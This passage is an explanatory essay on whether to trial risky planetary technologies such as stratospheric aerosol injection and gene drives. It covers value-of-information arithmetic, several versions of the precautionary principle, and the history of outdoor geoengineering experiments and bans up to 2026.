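A trial takes up the first period and brings no benefit of its own. If the side effect is real, the trial detects it with probability q, which is the trial's power. The planner then deploys only if the trial finds no harm. This plan is worth

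(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × (1 − q) × −60) = 8 − 12(1 − q)

With a perfect trial, the plan is worth 8, which is more than 6. But running the trial means forgoing the first period's benefit, so the trial has to be reliable enough to make up for that. This requires 8 − 12(1 − q) > 6, or q > 5/6, which is about 83%. A trial with 80% power, which many medical researchers would consider respectable, falls slightly short.

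If q is below 1/3, the plan has negative value, so the planner would do better never to deploy than to deploy after such a weak trial, even if the result is clean.

Waiting has option value because the planner can act on the trial's result. A planner who waited but learned nothing would expect to lose 4 by deploying in the second period (8 − 12), so they would not deploy and waiting would be worth 0. With a perfect trial, waiting is worth 8, so it is better than deploying at once, which is worth 6. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would compare 6 with 0 and deploy at once.

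This result depends on irreversibility. If the planner could safely stop deployment after the first period, deploying now would be worth at least 10, and the planner would have no reason to start with a trial that brought no benefit.

Real programmes also have more than two possible sizes. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that some of the standard conclusions need to change when developers can choose any level of development. In the example, suppose the trial is a weak but reversible deployment that brings a benefit of 4 in the first period. Its total value is 12 − 12(1 − q), so it beats immediate deployment if q is above 1/2. A trial that brings some benefit can be worth running even if it yields less information, provided that the operators can stop it.

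### A warning in time

In the example, the trial gives its answer before the planner commits to anything permanent. In a real programme, the harm may become permanent while researchers are still collecting data. Let D be the time it takes to detect the harm, R the time it then takes to stop the programme, and L the time at which the harm becomes irreversible. A warning is useful only if

D + R < L

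In the option-value calculation, q is therefore the probability that this condition holds if the harm is real. Detecting the harm a year too late counts the same as missing it. Any plan to increase the dose in stages has to meet this condition at each stage, for every serious harm it is meant to guard against.

A weaker dose does not always help. Suppose that SAI reduces a region's rainfall by a constant amount, and that the drier conditions gradually kill a forest. At full dose, researchers need 10 years to detect the change in rainfall, and the forest passes the point of recovery after 40 years. At half the dose, the forest lasts twice as long. But the effect on rainfall is half as large, so detecting it takes four times as long:

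| Share of full dose | Years to detect the change in rainfall | Years to detect the forest's decline | Years until the forest cannot recover |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 80 |
| 25% | 160 | 25 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 46 | 400 |

At a tenth of the dose, the forest is lost 600 years before researchers who monitor only rainfall detect the cause. Monitoring the forest itself works much better because its decline accumulates and stands out more each year, so the time needed to detect it grows only with the two-thirds power of the reduction in dose. For slow harms, what researchers measure can matter more than using a low dose. Both calculations assume that damage is proportional to dose and that natural variation is independent from year to year.

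The forest would also suffer damage while the programme was being phased out. If the full programme cools the planet by 1 °C, phasing it out at Parker and Irvine's rate takes 50 years. Because the dose falls steadily, the phase-out does as much damage as 25 years at full dose. Adding the 10 years before detection gives the equivalent of 35 years at full dose, just short of the 40 that would kill the forest. If detection took 16 years, the forest would be lost even if the operators began the phase-out immediately afterwards.

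Parker and Irvine suggest that scientists could study a programme that cools the planet by a few tenths of a degree, knowing that they could safely turn it off. This would reduce R almost to the year or two that the droplets take to fall out, but it would do little to reduce D. Cooling the planet by 0.4 °C needs a forcing of roughly 0.8 W/m², and at that strength scientists would need nearly 60 years to have even a 50% chance of detecting the predicted effect on Indian rainfall.

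### What waiting can cost

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. While researchers run a trial, global warming may destroy a coral reef or push a species to extinction. Schongart, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporary Warming, Lasting Losses* that economic damage from temporarily exceeding a temperature target might not be reversible within this century, even if the temperature later fell. In the two-period example, a perfect trial is worth only 2 more than immediate deployment, so permanent losses of more than 2 during the trial would make waiting worse than deploying immediately.

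A later start may also require a larger programme. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) compared starting SAI in 2035 and in 2045, and found that holding warming at about 1.5 °C took more sulfur after the delay. Waiting also does not keep SAI ready for use. Wake Smith (2024) estimates that going from a funded decision to the intended cooling would take roughly two decades, because the necessary aircraft do not exist. A government could keep the option open by developing aircraft while it waits, though this would create some of the industrial interests that Robock and his co-authors worried about.

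Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, and it is not obvious that a small deployment would teach them more than no deployment. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues (2021), in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, modelled a planner who does not know how strongly the climate amplifies warming or how well SAI cools it. Each year the planner observes

H = βT − φFg + ε

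Here H is next year's temperature after subtracting the influences the planner already knows, T is the current warming, F is the warming effect of greenhouse gases, g is the amount of SAI, and ε is random weather. The planner is trying to learn β, the strength of the climate's feedbacks, and φ, the effectiveness of SAI.

A small amount of SAI brings the first two terms closer to cancelling out, which makes H smaller compared with the weather and slows the planner's learning about both unknowns. Under current conditions in the model, more SAI speeds up learning about its effectiveness only beyond about 36.7 million tonnes of sulfur, far more than anyone plans to use in a test. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the need for information does not justify a small planet-wide experiment. Their planner still uses some SAI because it cools the planet.

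This result depends on the assumption that the planner cannot observe how much energy SAI keeps out and must infer everything from temperature. Satellites can measure reflected sunlight, so a real planner would learn about the cooling effect faster, though not necessarily about rainfall. Kelly and colleagues also leave out laboratory work and local experiments, so their result doesn't count against process experiments.

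Harding, Belaia and Keith (2023), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, estimate that reducing uncertainty about the effectiveness of solar geoengineering by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, mostly through less climate damage. They also find that wrongly ruling it out could cost roughly as much as trusting it too much. The $4.5 trillion is the value of the knowledge itself, and nobody has shown that any particular experiment would provide it. A trial with a 1% chance of reducing uncertainty that much would be worth about $45 billion on this estimate, before subtracting the cost of any harm it did.

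### Gene drives

Some trials cannot provide a warning in time because the trial itself is irreversible. The clearest example is releasing a gene drive, a piece of DNA that spreads through a population because it is inherited more often than an ordinary gene. A typical gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all of the animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives to wipe out malaria mosquitoes or make them unable to carry the parasite.

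With a perfect drive that does its carriers no harm, a gene copy in the next generation lacks the drive only if both of the parent's copies lacked it. If mating is random, the share of copies without the drive is therefore squared each generation. Starting with the drive in 1% of copies, the share that has it after n generations is

1 − 0.99^(2^n)

That is 72% after seven generations and more than 99.99% after ten. Mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year, so a release the size of a small trial could become a full deployment before researchers finished analysing the first results.

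Real drives are less efficient, and some animals develop resistance through mutations where the drive cuts. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018), Charleston Noble and colleagues modeled whether these limits would keep a trial contained. Resistance usually stopped a drive from reaching every animal, but even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to spread widely. A small release often invaded the local population and then others, even when very few animals moved between them. These results come from mathematical models, but confirming them in the wild would require a release that could spread in the same way.

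In *Conservation Demands Safe Gene Drive* (2017), Kevin Esvelt, who had helped to propose gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the geneticist Neil Gemmell compared releasing a self-spreading drive to introducing a highly invasive species. New Zealand might want to eliminate its possums, for example, but possums are native to Australia, and a drive that reached them there could do serious damage. Researchers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would be another irreversible release and would leave engineered DNA behind.

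In the two-period example, a release that always makes the harm permanent is equivalent to a trial with q = 0. Even if the release reveals the side effect perfectly, the planner can no longer avoid the loss of 60.

Esvelt and others have responded by designing drives that limit themselves. In a "daisy-chain" drive, one element helps a second to spread, and the second helps a third. Nothing helps the first, so it gradually disappears, and the others then stop spreading. Another design spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population, which lets researchers reverse it by releasing enough wild animals. Trials of these drives could show what happens to a valley's birds and bats when its mosquitoes disappear for a few years. They would provide much less evidence about how a self-spreading drive would evolve across a continent, and a rare mutation might turn a self-limiting drive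 into one that keeps spreading.

Field researchers have so far been even more cautious. By the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene drive into the wild. Target Malaria, a research group developing gene drives, planned to begin with modified mosquitoes that carry no drive. It released sterile males in Burkina Faso in 2019 and, in August 2025, fertile males whose offspring are mostly male. Later that month the government suspended the project. The modification was designed to die out without further releases, so the suspension could end the experiment. A government that changed its mind a year after releasing a self-spreading drive probably could not end the experiment by suspending it.

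Containment can also fail in trials of organisms that spread naturally. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia. The virus reached the mainland that October, probably carried by insects, and spread across much of the country within two years. Many farmers were delighted because rabbits were a serious pest, but the accidental escape had settled whether to release the virus before the trial was finished.

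### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was partly meant to show how a nuclear explosion in space would affect the Earth's radiation belts, where the planet's magnetic field traps fast-moving particles.

The military had already run smaller trials in 1958, when it exploded three bombs of 1 to 2 kilotons above the South Atlantic. The artificial belts of electrons they created faded within weeks. Some scientists, including the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, objected to the much larger test. President Kennedy told reporters in May 1962 that James Van Allen, who had discovered the natural belts, did not expect the test to affect them.

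Starfish Prime produced a far more intense radiation belt than expected, and some of its electrons remained for about five years. The radiation damaged or disabled at least six satellites, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. It also contributed to the failure of Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion. The explosion's electromagnetic pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 km away.

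The new radiation belt was temporary, but nobody could remove it, and satellites were failing within months. Researchers detected the radiation almost immediately, but by then the only decision left was whether to explode another bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both did so later that year, before agreeing in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in space.

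## The precautionary principle applied to trials

When a trial could do lasting damage, as Starfish Prime did, somebody has to decide whether to allow it before the evidence exists. For such decisions, many laws and treaties recommend the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". The principle has many versions, and people have used it to argue both for and against trials of risky technologies.

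### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration* at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage.

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

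Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay and requires little else. A government can comply while rejecting a measure as too expensive or acting on weak evidence. The Wingspread wording requires governments to act and proponents to provide proof, but does not specify how much. Trials alone could not show that a planet-wide programme's risk was below 1 in 1,000, because the programme counts as a single exposure. Tanja Rechnitzer, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls it a misconception that proponents must prove absolute safety. They have to meet some agreed threshold, and for SAI the choice of threshold could determine whether they can.

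Supporters and opponents of SAI can both appeal to Principle 15, supporters by describing SAI as a measure against global warming and opponents by describing a ban on SAI as a measure against drought. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the Rio wording emphasises the danger of inaction and the Wingspread wording the danger of action, but that this difference is unimportant. For example, one could describe burning fossil fuels as a reckless experiment that precaution requires people to stop.

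### A rule that forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, such as Principle 15. He considers them truisms, but useful ones, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly steps against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

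Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance because regulation creates risks too. Delaying a new drug protects patients from its side effects but also denies them its benefits, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Applied to SAI, his argument runs as follows:

1. The principle forbids any option that carries a plausible risk to health or the environment.
2. Deploying SAI carries such a risk, because it might weaken a monsoon.
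3. Letting the planet warm without SAI also carries one, because more people might die from heat.
4. So do the alternatives. Burning less coal, for example, removes sulfate particles that have been cooling the planet, as the switch to cleaner ship fuel did.

The principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

Even if the principle covers only what people do, it still applies to leaving SAI alone, because a government ban is an action and the warming itself comes from human activity. Rechnitzer reports the reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man, since most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Limiting the principle to severe harms does not help much with SAI, because a failed monsoon and unchecked warming could both be severe.

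Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they look at one risk at a time, feel losses more keenly than missed benefits, and wrongly assume nature is benign. Someone worried about SAI may picture a drought it causes but not a heatwave it prevents.

The most promising replies accept that SAI and warming are both risky, and narrow the range of risks that the principle forbids.

### When the worst case should decide

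The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken alone, this rule can be absurdly cautious. If one policy yields a benefit of either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

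Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Neither SAI nor unchecked warming guarantees an acceptable minimum, so a choice between them fails the second condition. Gardiner's principle then doesn't apply, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the government without guidance. If deep emissions cuts guaranteed a tolerable climate, the principle could justify choosing them over both SAI and unchecked warming.

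Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that was sure to prevent a catastrophe, but real environmental policy involves harder choices. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about precaution, and argues that practices from navigation match those intuitions better.

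Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary, since treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximising the expected benefit gives the same advice in the same cases. Rechnitzer replies that this treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the odds. The cube factory example also counts against Bognar, because "equally likely" can mean different things depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

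### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel treats the principle as a sentence with three blanks: if an activity might cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence reaches a certain level, take a certain precaution. People can fill in the blanks differently for different problems, but the resulting rule must be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the rule must not condemn the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means preferring the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. He adds a general requirement that scientific uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat.

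To complete the rule, Steel recommends choosing the harm to avoid and then the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule is consistent. In an invented assessment of SAI, the harm might be a famine affecting millions of people:

| Evidence needed to rule an option out | Unchecked warming | SAI | Deep emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
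| Support from several models | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Strong direct evidence | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

The standard in the top row rules out every option, which is Sunstein's paralysis. The middle row has the lowest standard that leaves any option available, so the government should cut emissions and reject SAI. But if other countries refused to cut their emissions, deep cuts might not be available. The middle row would then rule out all the remaining options, and the government would have to use the bottom row, which allows SAI. Under Steel's version, people who agree about all the science but disagree about politics can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

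Efficiency is also hard to apply. Running SAI might cost $12.5 billion a year, according to the estimate Parker and Irvine used. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5% by 2050, and even 1% is more than $1 trillion a year. SAI looks far cheaper on these figures, but they don't include its side effects, whose size is disputed.

A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel never properly defines "catastrophic" or "irreversible". The reviewer also worries that the same harm could be counted two or three times, because Steel wants caution in both the science and the decision. In the earlier monsoon example, a trial gave a best estimate of a 4% loss of rain and a cautious upper limit of 10%. A regulator who doubled that limit for safety would plan for a 20% loss, five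 times the best estimate.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They would forbid an action that might cause ruin unless it is nearly certain to be safe. For smaller or local harms, they would weigh costs against benefits.

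They argue that even a tiny risk of ruin becomes a near-certainty if people take it often enough. If each action has a probability p of causing ruin, and the actions are independent, the chance of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a risk of 1 in 1,000 taken 1,000 times, the chance of surviving is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is about 63%:

| Times people take a 1 in 1,000 risk | Chance of ruin |
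|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because whoever finds one such risk reasonable will also find the next one reasonable. This is a strong argument against taking such risks repeatedly, for example in a programme that runs one every year. It is a weaker argument against taking a single 0.1% risk, because the chance of ruin stays at 0.1% if the risk isn't repeated. A society could also decide to accept no more than ten risks of this size, for a total of about 1%. If each risk were half as large as the one before, starting at 0.1%, the total would stay below 0.2% however many risks the society took.

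They also argue that ruin lasts forever and so does infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This is a problem when every option has some chance of ruin. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 with SAI and 1 in 10 without it, the expected harm is infinite either way, so comparing expected harms gives no reason to prefer either option. The government could instead choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, but in this case that would mean deploying SAI.

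Taleb and colleagues distrust adding one intervention to fix the effects of another. They prefer to remove the cause of a threat, which for global warming means cutting emissions. They add that people who doubt climate models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The same reasoning applies to models that predict mild side effects from stratospheric aerosol injection.

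Paul and Read argue against geoengineering in *Geoengineering as a Response to the Climate Crisis*. They want people to cut emissions and restore forests instead, but they think the world is very unlikely to do so in time. If they are right, a government may have to choose between dangerous warming and a dangerous intervention, and advice to remove the cause of warming won't help it choose.

### Telling credible catastrophes from conceivable ones

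People can imagine a catastrophe following from almost anything, so every version of the principle needs a minimum standard of evidence. Hopster argues that a threat must meet this standard before its severity can reduce the amount of evidence required. Otherwise, anyone could make up for a lack of evidence by imagining something worse. His example is the fear that 5G phone networks will cause widespread illness, which would be very serious if true but has no credible scientific basis.

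David Resnik, another philosopher, suggests judging plausibility as scientists judge hypotheses, by asking whether a threat fits with what is already known, explains the evidence, and has precedents. A drought in the Sahel after SAI concentrated in one hemisphere does well on this test because the mechanism is known, simulations reproduce the drought, and past eruptions give it some support.

A mechanism for harm is not enough to justify precaution, though. Because weather is chaotic, a 10-tonne release could lead to a hurricane, but it is just as likely to prevent one. Taleb and colleagues say it is unclear whether a butterfly could ever cause a hurricane, which is hard to reconcile with Lorenz's work. They argue more convincingly that life has survived trillions of small disturbances, so one more is no reason for precaution.

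It is less clear what to do with a probability from a model that might be wrong. In the earlier example, a model put the risk of severe monsoon failure at 0.1%, but allowing for a 10% chance that the model was inadequate raised the estimate to about 0.6%. If the government took threats seriously only at 0.5% or above, it would act on this risk only if it made that allowance. Hopster discusses this as an "aggregation puzzle", because regulators have to combine the probability of harm with their confidence in the evidence for it.

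A plausibility requirement can also miss serious harms. In 1930, nobody could have named a mechanism by which refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, so CFCs would have passed. Taleb and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the effects of an action could spread through the whole system, even if nobody can say what the harm would be. That test would have flagged CFCs, which spread worldwide and last for decades. But it would also flag helium from party balloons, which spreads worldwide, lasts far longer and does no harm. The test is useful for choosing what to investigate, but regulators who used it alone would forbid too much.

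### Flights, faint hazes and bans

The versions differ less about process experiments than about planet-wide releases. The following is how they would most naturally apply:

| Version | 10-tonne flight | Sub-scale deployment | Ban on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Allowed | Allowed, but uncertainty cannot excuse a failure to limit serious risks | Allowed but not required |
| Wingspread | Allowed if proponents show that it is safe enough | The same, but much harder to show | The likely result if proponents fail |
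| Gardiner | No unacceptable outcome, so allowed | Forbidden only if doing without it guarantees an acceptable outcome | Required only on the same condition |
| Steel | Allowed, and perhaps recommended as research | Depends on the standard of evidence | Ruled out if it leaves people exposed to an equally credible catastrophe |
| Taleb and colleagues | Outside the principle | Forbidden if it might cause ruin | Needed only for the planet-wide release |

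Taleb and colleagues do not apply the precautionary principle to small-scale pollution, because harm usually grows faster than the dose. They accept small amounts of nuclear power because its risks can stay local, but oppose genetically modified crops in any amount because the crops might spread. By the same reasoning, they should have little objection to a 10-tonne flight but a strong one to releasing even a few mosquitoes with a self-spreading gene drive. Their argument about crops is open to question, because crops can spread without causing ruin, and many survive poorly without farmers.

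A sub-scale deployment is a harder case for Taleb and colleagues. It would affect the whole planet, but they also put great weight on what nature has already survived. Nature has survived past volcanic eruptions, so a deployment lasting a year or two could probably pass their precautionary test, but one lasting decades could not.

Banning both kinds of trial would prevent any harm they might do, but it would also give up the chance to learn from them. A ban would be a reasonable precaution if nobody was ever going to use SAI. If a government later used SAI in an emergency, it would know less about the side effects because of the ban.

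### Requiring trials and forbidding them

The strictest precautionary rules often require trials. Companies may not sell a new drug until they have tested it, because regulators put the burden of proof on them. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version partly because it makes companies research the risks of their products before anyone is harmed. Another version, which Sunstein takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, requires regulators to keep an activity safely below the level at which harm has been found or predicted. They cannot do that for SAI without some evidence of where that level is.

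Paul and Read use the same burden of proof to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that only full deployment could show what geoengineering does, so nobody can test it in a precautionary way. Governments have also used precautionary language in treaty decisions on geoengineering.

Supporters and opponents of trials can agree that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) might cause serious harm and that nobody should deploy it without evidence of safety. They disagree about whether a trial can be large enough to reveal the harm but too small to cause it. People who think such a trial is possible can demand one as a precaution, while those who don't can oppose trials on the same principle.

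A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let h be the probability that SAI has a hidden catastrophic effect, and d the probability that somebody will deploy it if no trial reveals the effect. Let q be the trial's power to detect the effect in time, and t the probability that the trial itself causes a catastrophe. If t is small, the total risk of catastrophe is approximately

without a trial: d × h

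with a trial: t + d × h × (1 − q)

The trial therefore reduces the risk if

t < d × h × q

If h is 1%, d is 50% and q is 80%, the trial is a worthwhile precaution as long as its own risk is below 0.4%. If q is only 2%, the trial's risk must be below 0.01%. If nobody would ever deploy SAI, d is zero and no risk from a trial is worth taking. These limits hold only if the trial does not make deployment more likely.

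Releasing a self-spreading gene drive, even in a trial, makes any hidden harm permanent, so t is as large as h. Such a trial can never reduce the risk, since d × q cannot be more than 1. A 10-tonne flight has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so it could be worthwhile even if it only slightly improved the odds of finding one, for example by correcting a climate model. The value of a sub-scale deployment depends on the harm. A ten-year trial would be a poor precaution against a weaker monsoon, because natural variation would probably hide the change, but the trial might reveal an unexpectedly large effect on global temperature.

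## The dispute over outdoor geoengineering experiments

Nobody has yet tried a planet-wide release for research, even a weak one. The public fights over geoengineering trials have been about much smaller experiments, one of which would have sprayed only water. Opponents have stopped several of them, mostly because of what the experiments might lead to.

### Experiments since 2009

In early 2009, German and Indian scientists on the research ship Polarstern added about 4 tonnes of iron to a 300 km² patch of the Southern Ocean and followed it for 39 days, in an iron-fertilisation experiment called LOHAFEX. Germany's environment ministry had tried to stop them, but the research ministry let them go ahead after outside reviewers found no environmental danger. Chlorophyll in the water doubled, but tiny animals ate much of the new growth and little carbon sank. The water had too little dissolved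 silica for diatoms, algae with heavy glassy shells. In a 2004 experiment in water with more silica, at least half of the bloom sank below 1,000 metres. Extrapolating from just one of these patches to the whole ocean could have given a badly wrong result.

SPICE, a British project, planned an equipment test in 2011. A balloon would hold a hose 1 km above a disused airfield in Norfolk, and the hose would spray about 150 litres of water, so engineers could see how a much taller version might behave in the wind. Campaigners called it the "Trojan Hose". The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people involved had filed for similar technology.

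Harvard's SCoPEx was a true process experiment. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues wanted to release up to 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon about 20 km up, and fly the balloon back through the plume to measure it. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, was to release nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. According to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, Harvard announced in 2024 that the experiment would not go ahead.

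In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying a mist of sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They wanted to know whether the particles stayed the right size for marine cloud brightening in outdoor air. City officials stopped the test within weeks, and the council voted in June not to let it resume, although the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health. The Daily Climate's *Local officials end cloud brightening experiment in Alameda, California* quotes Keutsch's warning that cancelling such a small experiment could add to public confusion about the research. The researchers had contributed to that confusion themselves. According to SRM360, a non-profit that publishes information on solar geoengineering, internal documents obtained by Politico show that the team had proposed much larger experiments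 to a funder and had decided not to publicize the Alameda test beforehand.

Cloud brightening has faced fewer obstacles in Australia. In March 2020, Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University and his colleagues sprayed seawater through 100 nozzles from a boat near the Great Barrier Reef, and they have since returned with larger sprayers. They aim to shade corals during heatwaves, so people who live near the experiment might benefit from it, while those living near the USS Hornet had no comparable reason to welcome the spraying there.

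### Treaties and bans

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which almost every country except the United States has joined, agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis. They made an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting", provided that researchers need specific data and first assess the possible effects on the environment. The decision is not legally binding, and it does not define "small" or specify whether the open air can be a controlled setting. If it can, a 10-tonne release of sulfur dioxide would probably qualify for the exception, but no outdoor experiment would qualify if the phrase means a laboratory.

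The wording of an earlier exception had already caused trouble for LOHAFEX, an ocean fertilisation experiment. In 2008 the same governments had agreed to allow small fertilisation studies only in coastal waters, but the experiment's ship, the Polarstern, was heading for the open ocean, where any large-scale fertilisation would take place.

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, instead regulates activities by their purpose. Its parties agreed in 2008 to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. In 2012 a Canadian venture put about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate into the Pacific, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The following year the parties adopted an amendment that would make the restriction binding and let them extend it to other marine techniques. Two-thirds of the parties have to accept the amendment before it takes effect, and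 by 2025 only a handful had.

National and state bans go further. In 2022, Make Sunsets, a small US company that sells "cooling credits", launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico without permission. The backlash led Mexico to ban all solar geoengineering experiments, according to Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000.

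The Tennessee and Florida laws apply to releases of any size that are intended to change the temperature, the weather or the sunlight. Spraying a bucket of seawater to brighten a cloud could therefore be a crime, but the laws don't stop a power station from emitting thousands of tonnes of sulfur dioxide. A researcher who released particles only to see how they grow might argue that the law did not apply, but few universities would want to test that argument in court.

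### Britain's £56.8 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, announced most of the projects in its climate cooling programme in spring 2025. SRM360 called it the largest single source of money for solar geoengineering research in the world. Of its 22 projects, five involve outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes their progress, and ARIA (2026) gives the awards and planned sizes in a letter to a member of the public:

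| Experiment | Award | Largest trial under discussion | State in 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice, Canada | £9.9m | 1 km² of ice | Began in January |
| Brightening clouds, Great Barrier Reef | £1m, perhaps rising to £5m | 10 km by 10 km, over 5 to 6 weeks | Further outdoor tests planned |
| Seawater spray, UK | £6.1m | Cloud 10 km long and a few hundred metres wide | No outdoor test before 2028 |
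| Electrically charged fog, UK | £2m | About 100 m by 100 m | Fog tests planned for winter 2027 |
| Mineral dust in the stratosphere | £5.5m | Milligrams, none of it released | Choosing possible sites |

The sea-ice team pumps seawater onto the ice in winter, where it freezes quickly. In an earlier trial in 2024–25, flooded areas ended the winter up to 32 cm thicker than untreated ice, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026), and they seemed to melt more slowly. Because the untreated ice was nearby and served as a control, the trial gives good evidence that flooding thickens ice locally, but it doesn't show how flooding a large part of the Arctic, where winter ice covers roughly 14 million km², would affect wildlife or the weather.

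Researchers from the cancelled projects run some of the other projects. Hugh Hunt, who worked on the SPICE balloon, and Keutsch, from SCoPEx, are studying how limestone and other minerals age in the stratosphere. A solar-powered glider will carry the samples up in a container and bring all of them back. Watson is building drones to fly through volcanic plumes and take measurements. All three researchers once wanted to release material into the atmosphere, but a decade after SPICE, neither of these projects involves doing so.

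### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised about as much money as ARIA plans to spend. Two former Israeli government physicists, Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, founded it in 2023 with the particle physicist Eli Waxman. The company raised $15 million in early 2024 and $60 million in October 2025. According to Heatmap, it wants to have particles, aircraft and monitoring equipment ready by about 2030, and says it will take part in deployment only if governments lead it. Young reports that the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm and hopes for US government contracts.

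For years the company would not say what its particles contained. In May 2026 it disclosed that they use amorphous silica, a common food additive, and calcium carbonate, the material SCoPEx had planned to release. SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected reactions from scientists. Keith liked the work on particle coatings but thought the company was still a few orders of magnitude away from dispersing particles well enough for practical use. Ali Akherati of Reflective said that sulfuric acid already in the stratosphere would condense on the particles and make their surfaces behave like ordinary sulfate droplets. If he is right, there is less reason to expect solid particles to make small releases a better guide to large ones.

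Spector told Heatmap that each million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about half a degree, roughly three to seven times what climate models predict for a million tonnes of sulfur dioxide. Nobody has tested this claim outdoors at a scale that would confirm it.

It is unclear what, if anything, Stardust has tested outdoors. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* reported that the first experiments could begin in April 2026. SRM360's *Stardust*, part of a tracker of outdoor experiments, lists the dates, location and type of experiment as undisclosed, but adds that the company appears to have done some outdoor work already. In April 2026, Stardust (2026) wrote to researchers that the debate should move on from whether to study sunlight reflection to what a safe version would look like. Yedvab also promised independent validation, in a statement included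 in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (Irvine, 2026), but outsiders cannot validate an experiment if they don't know where or when it took place.

### Harm from the experiment itself

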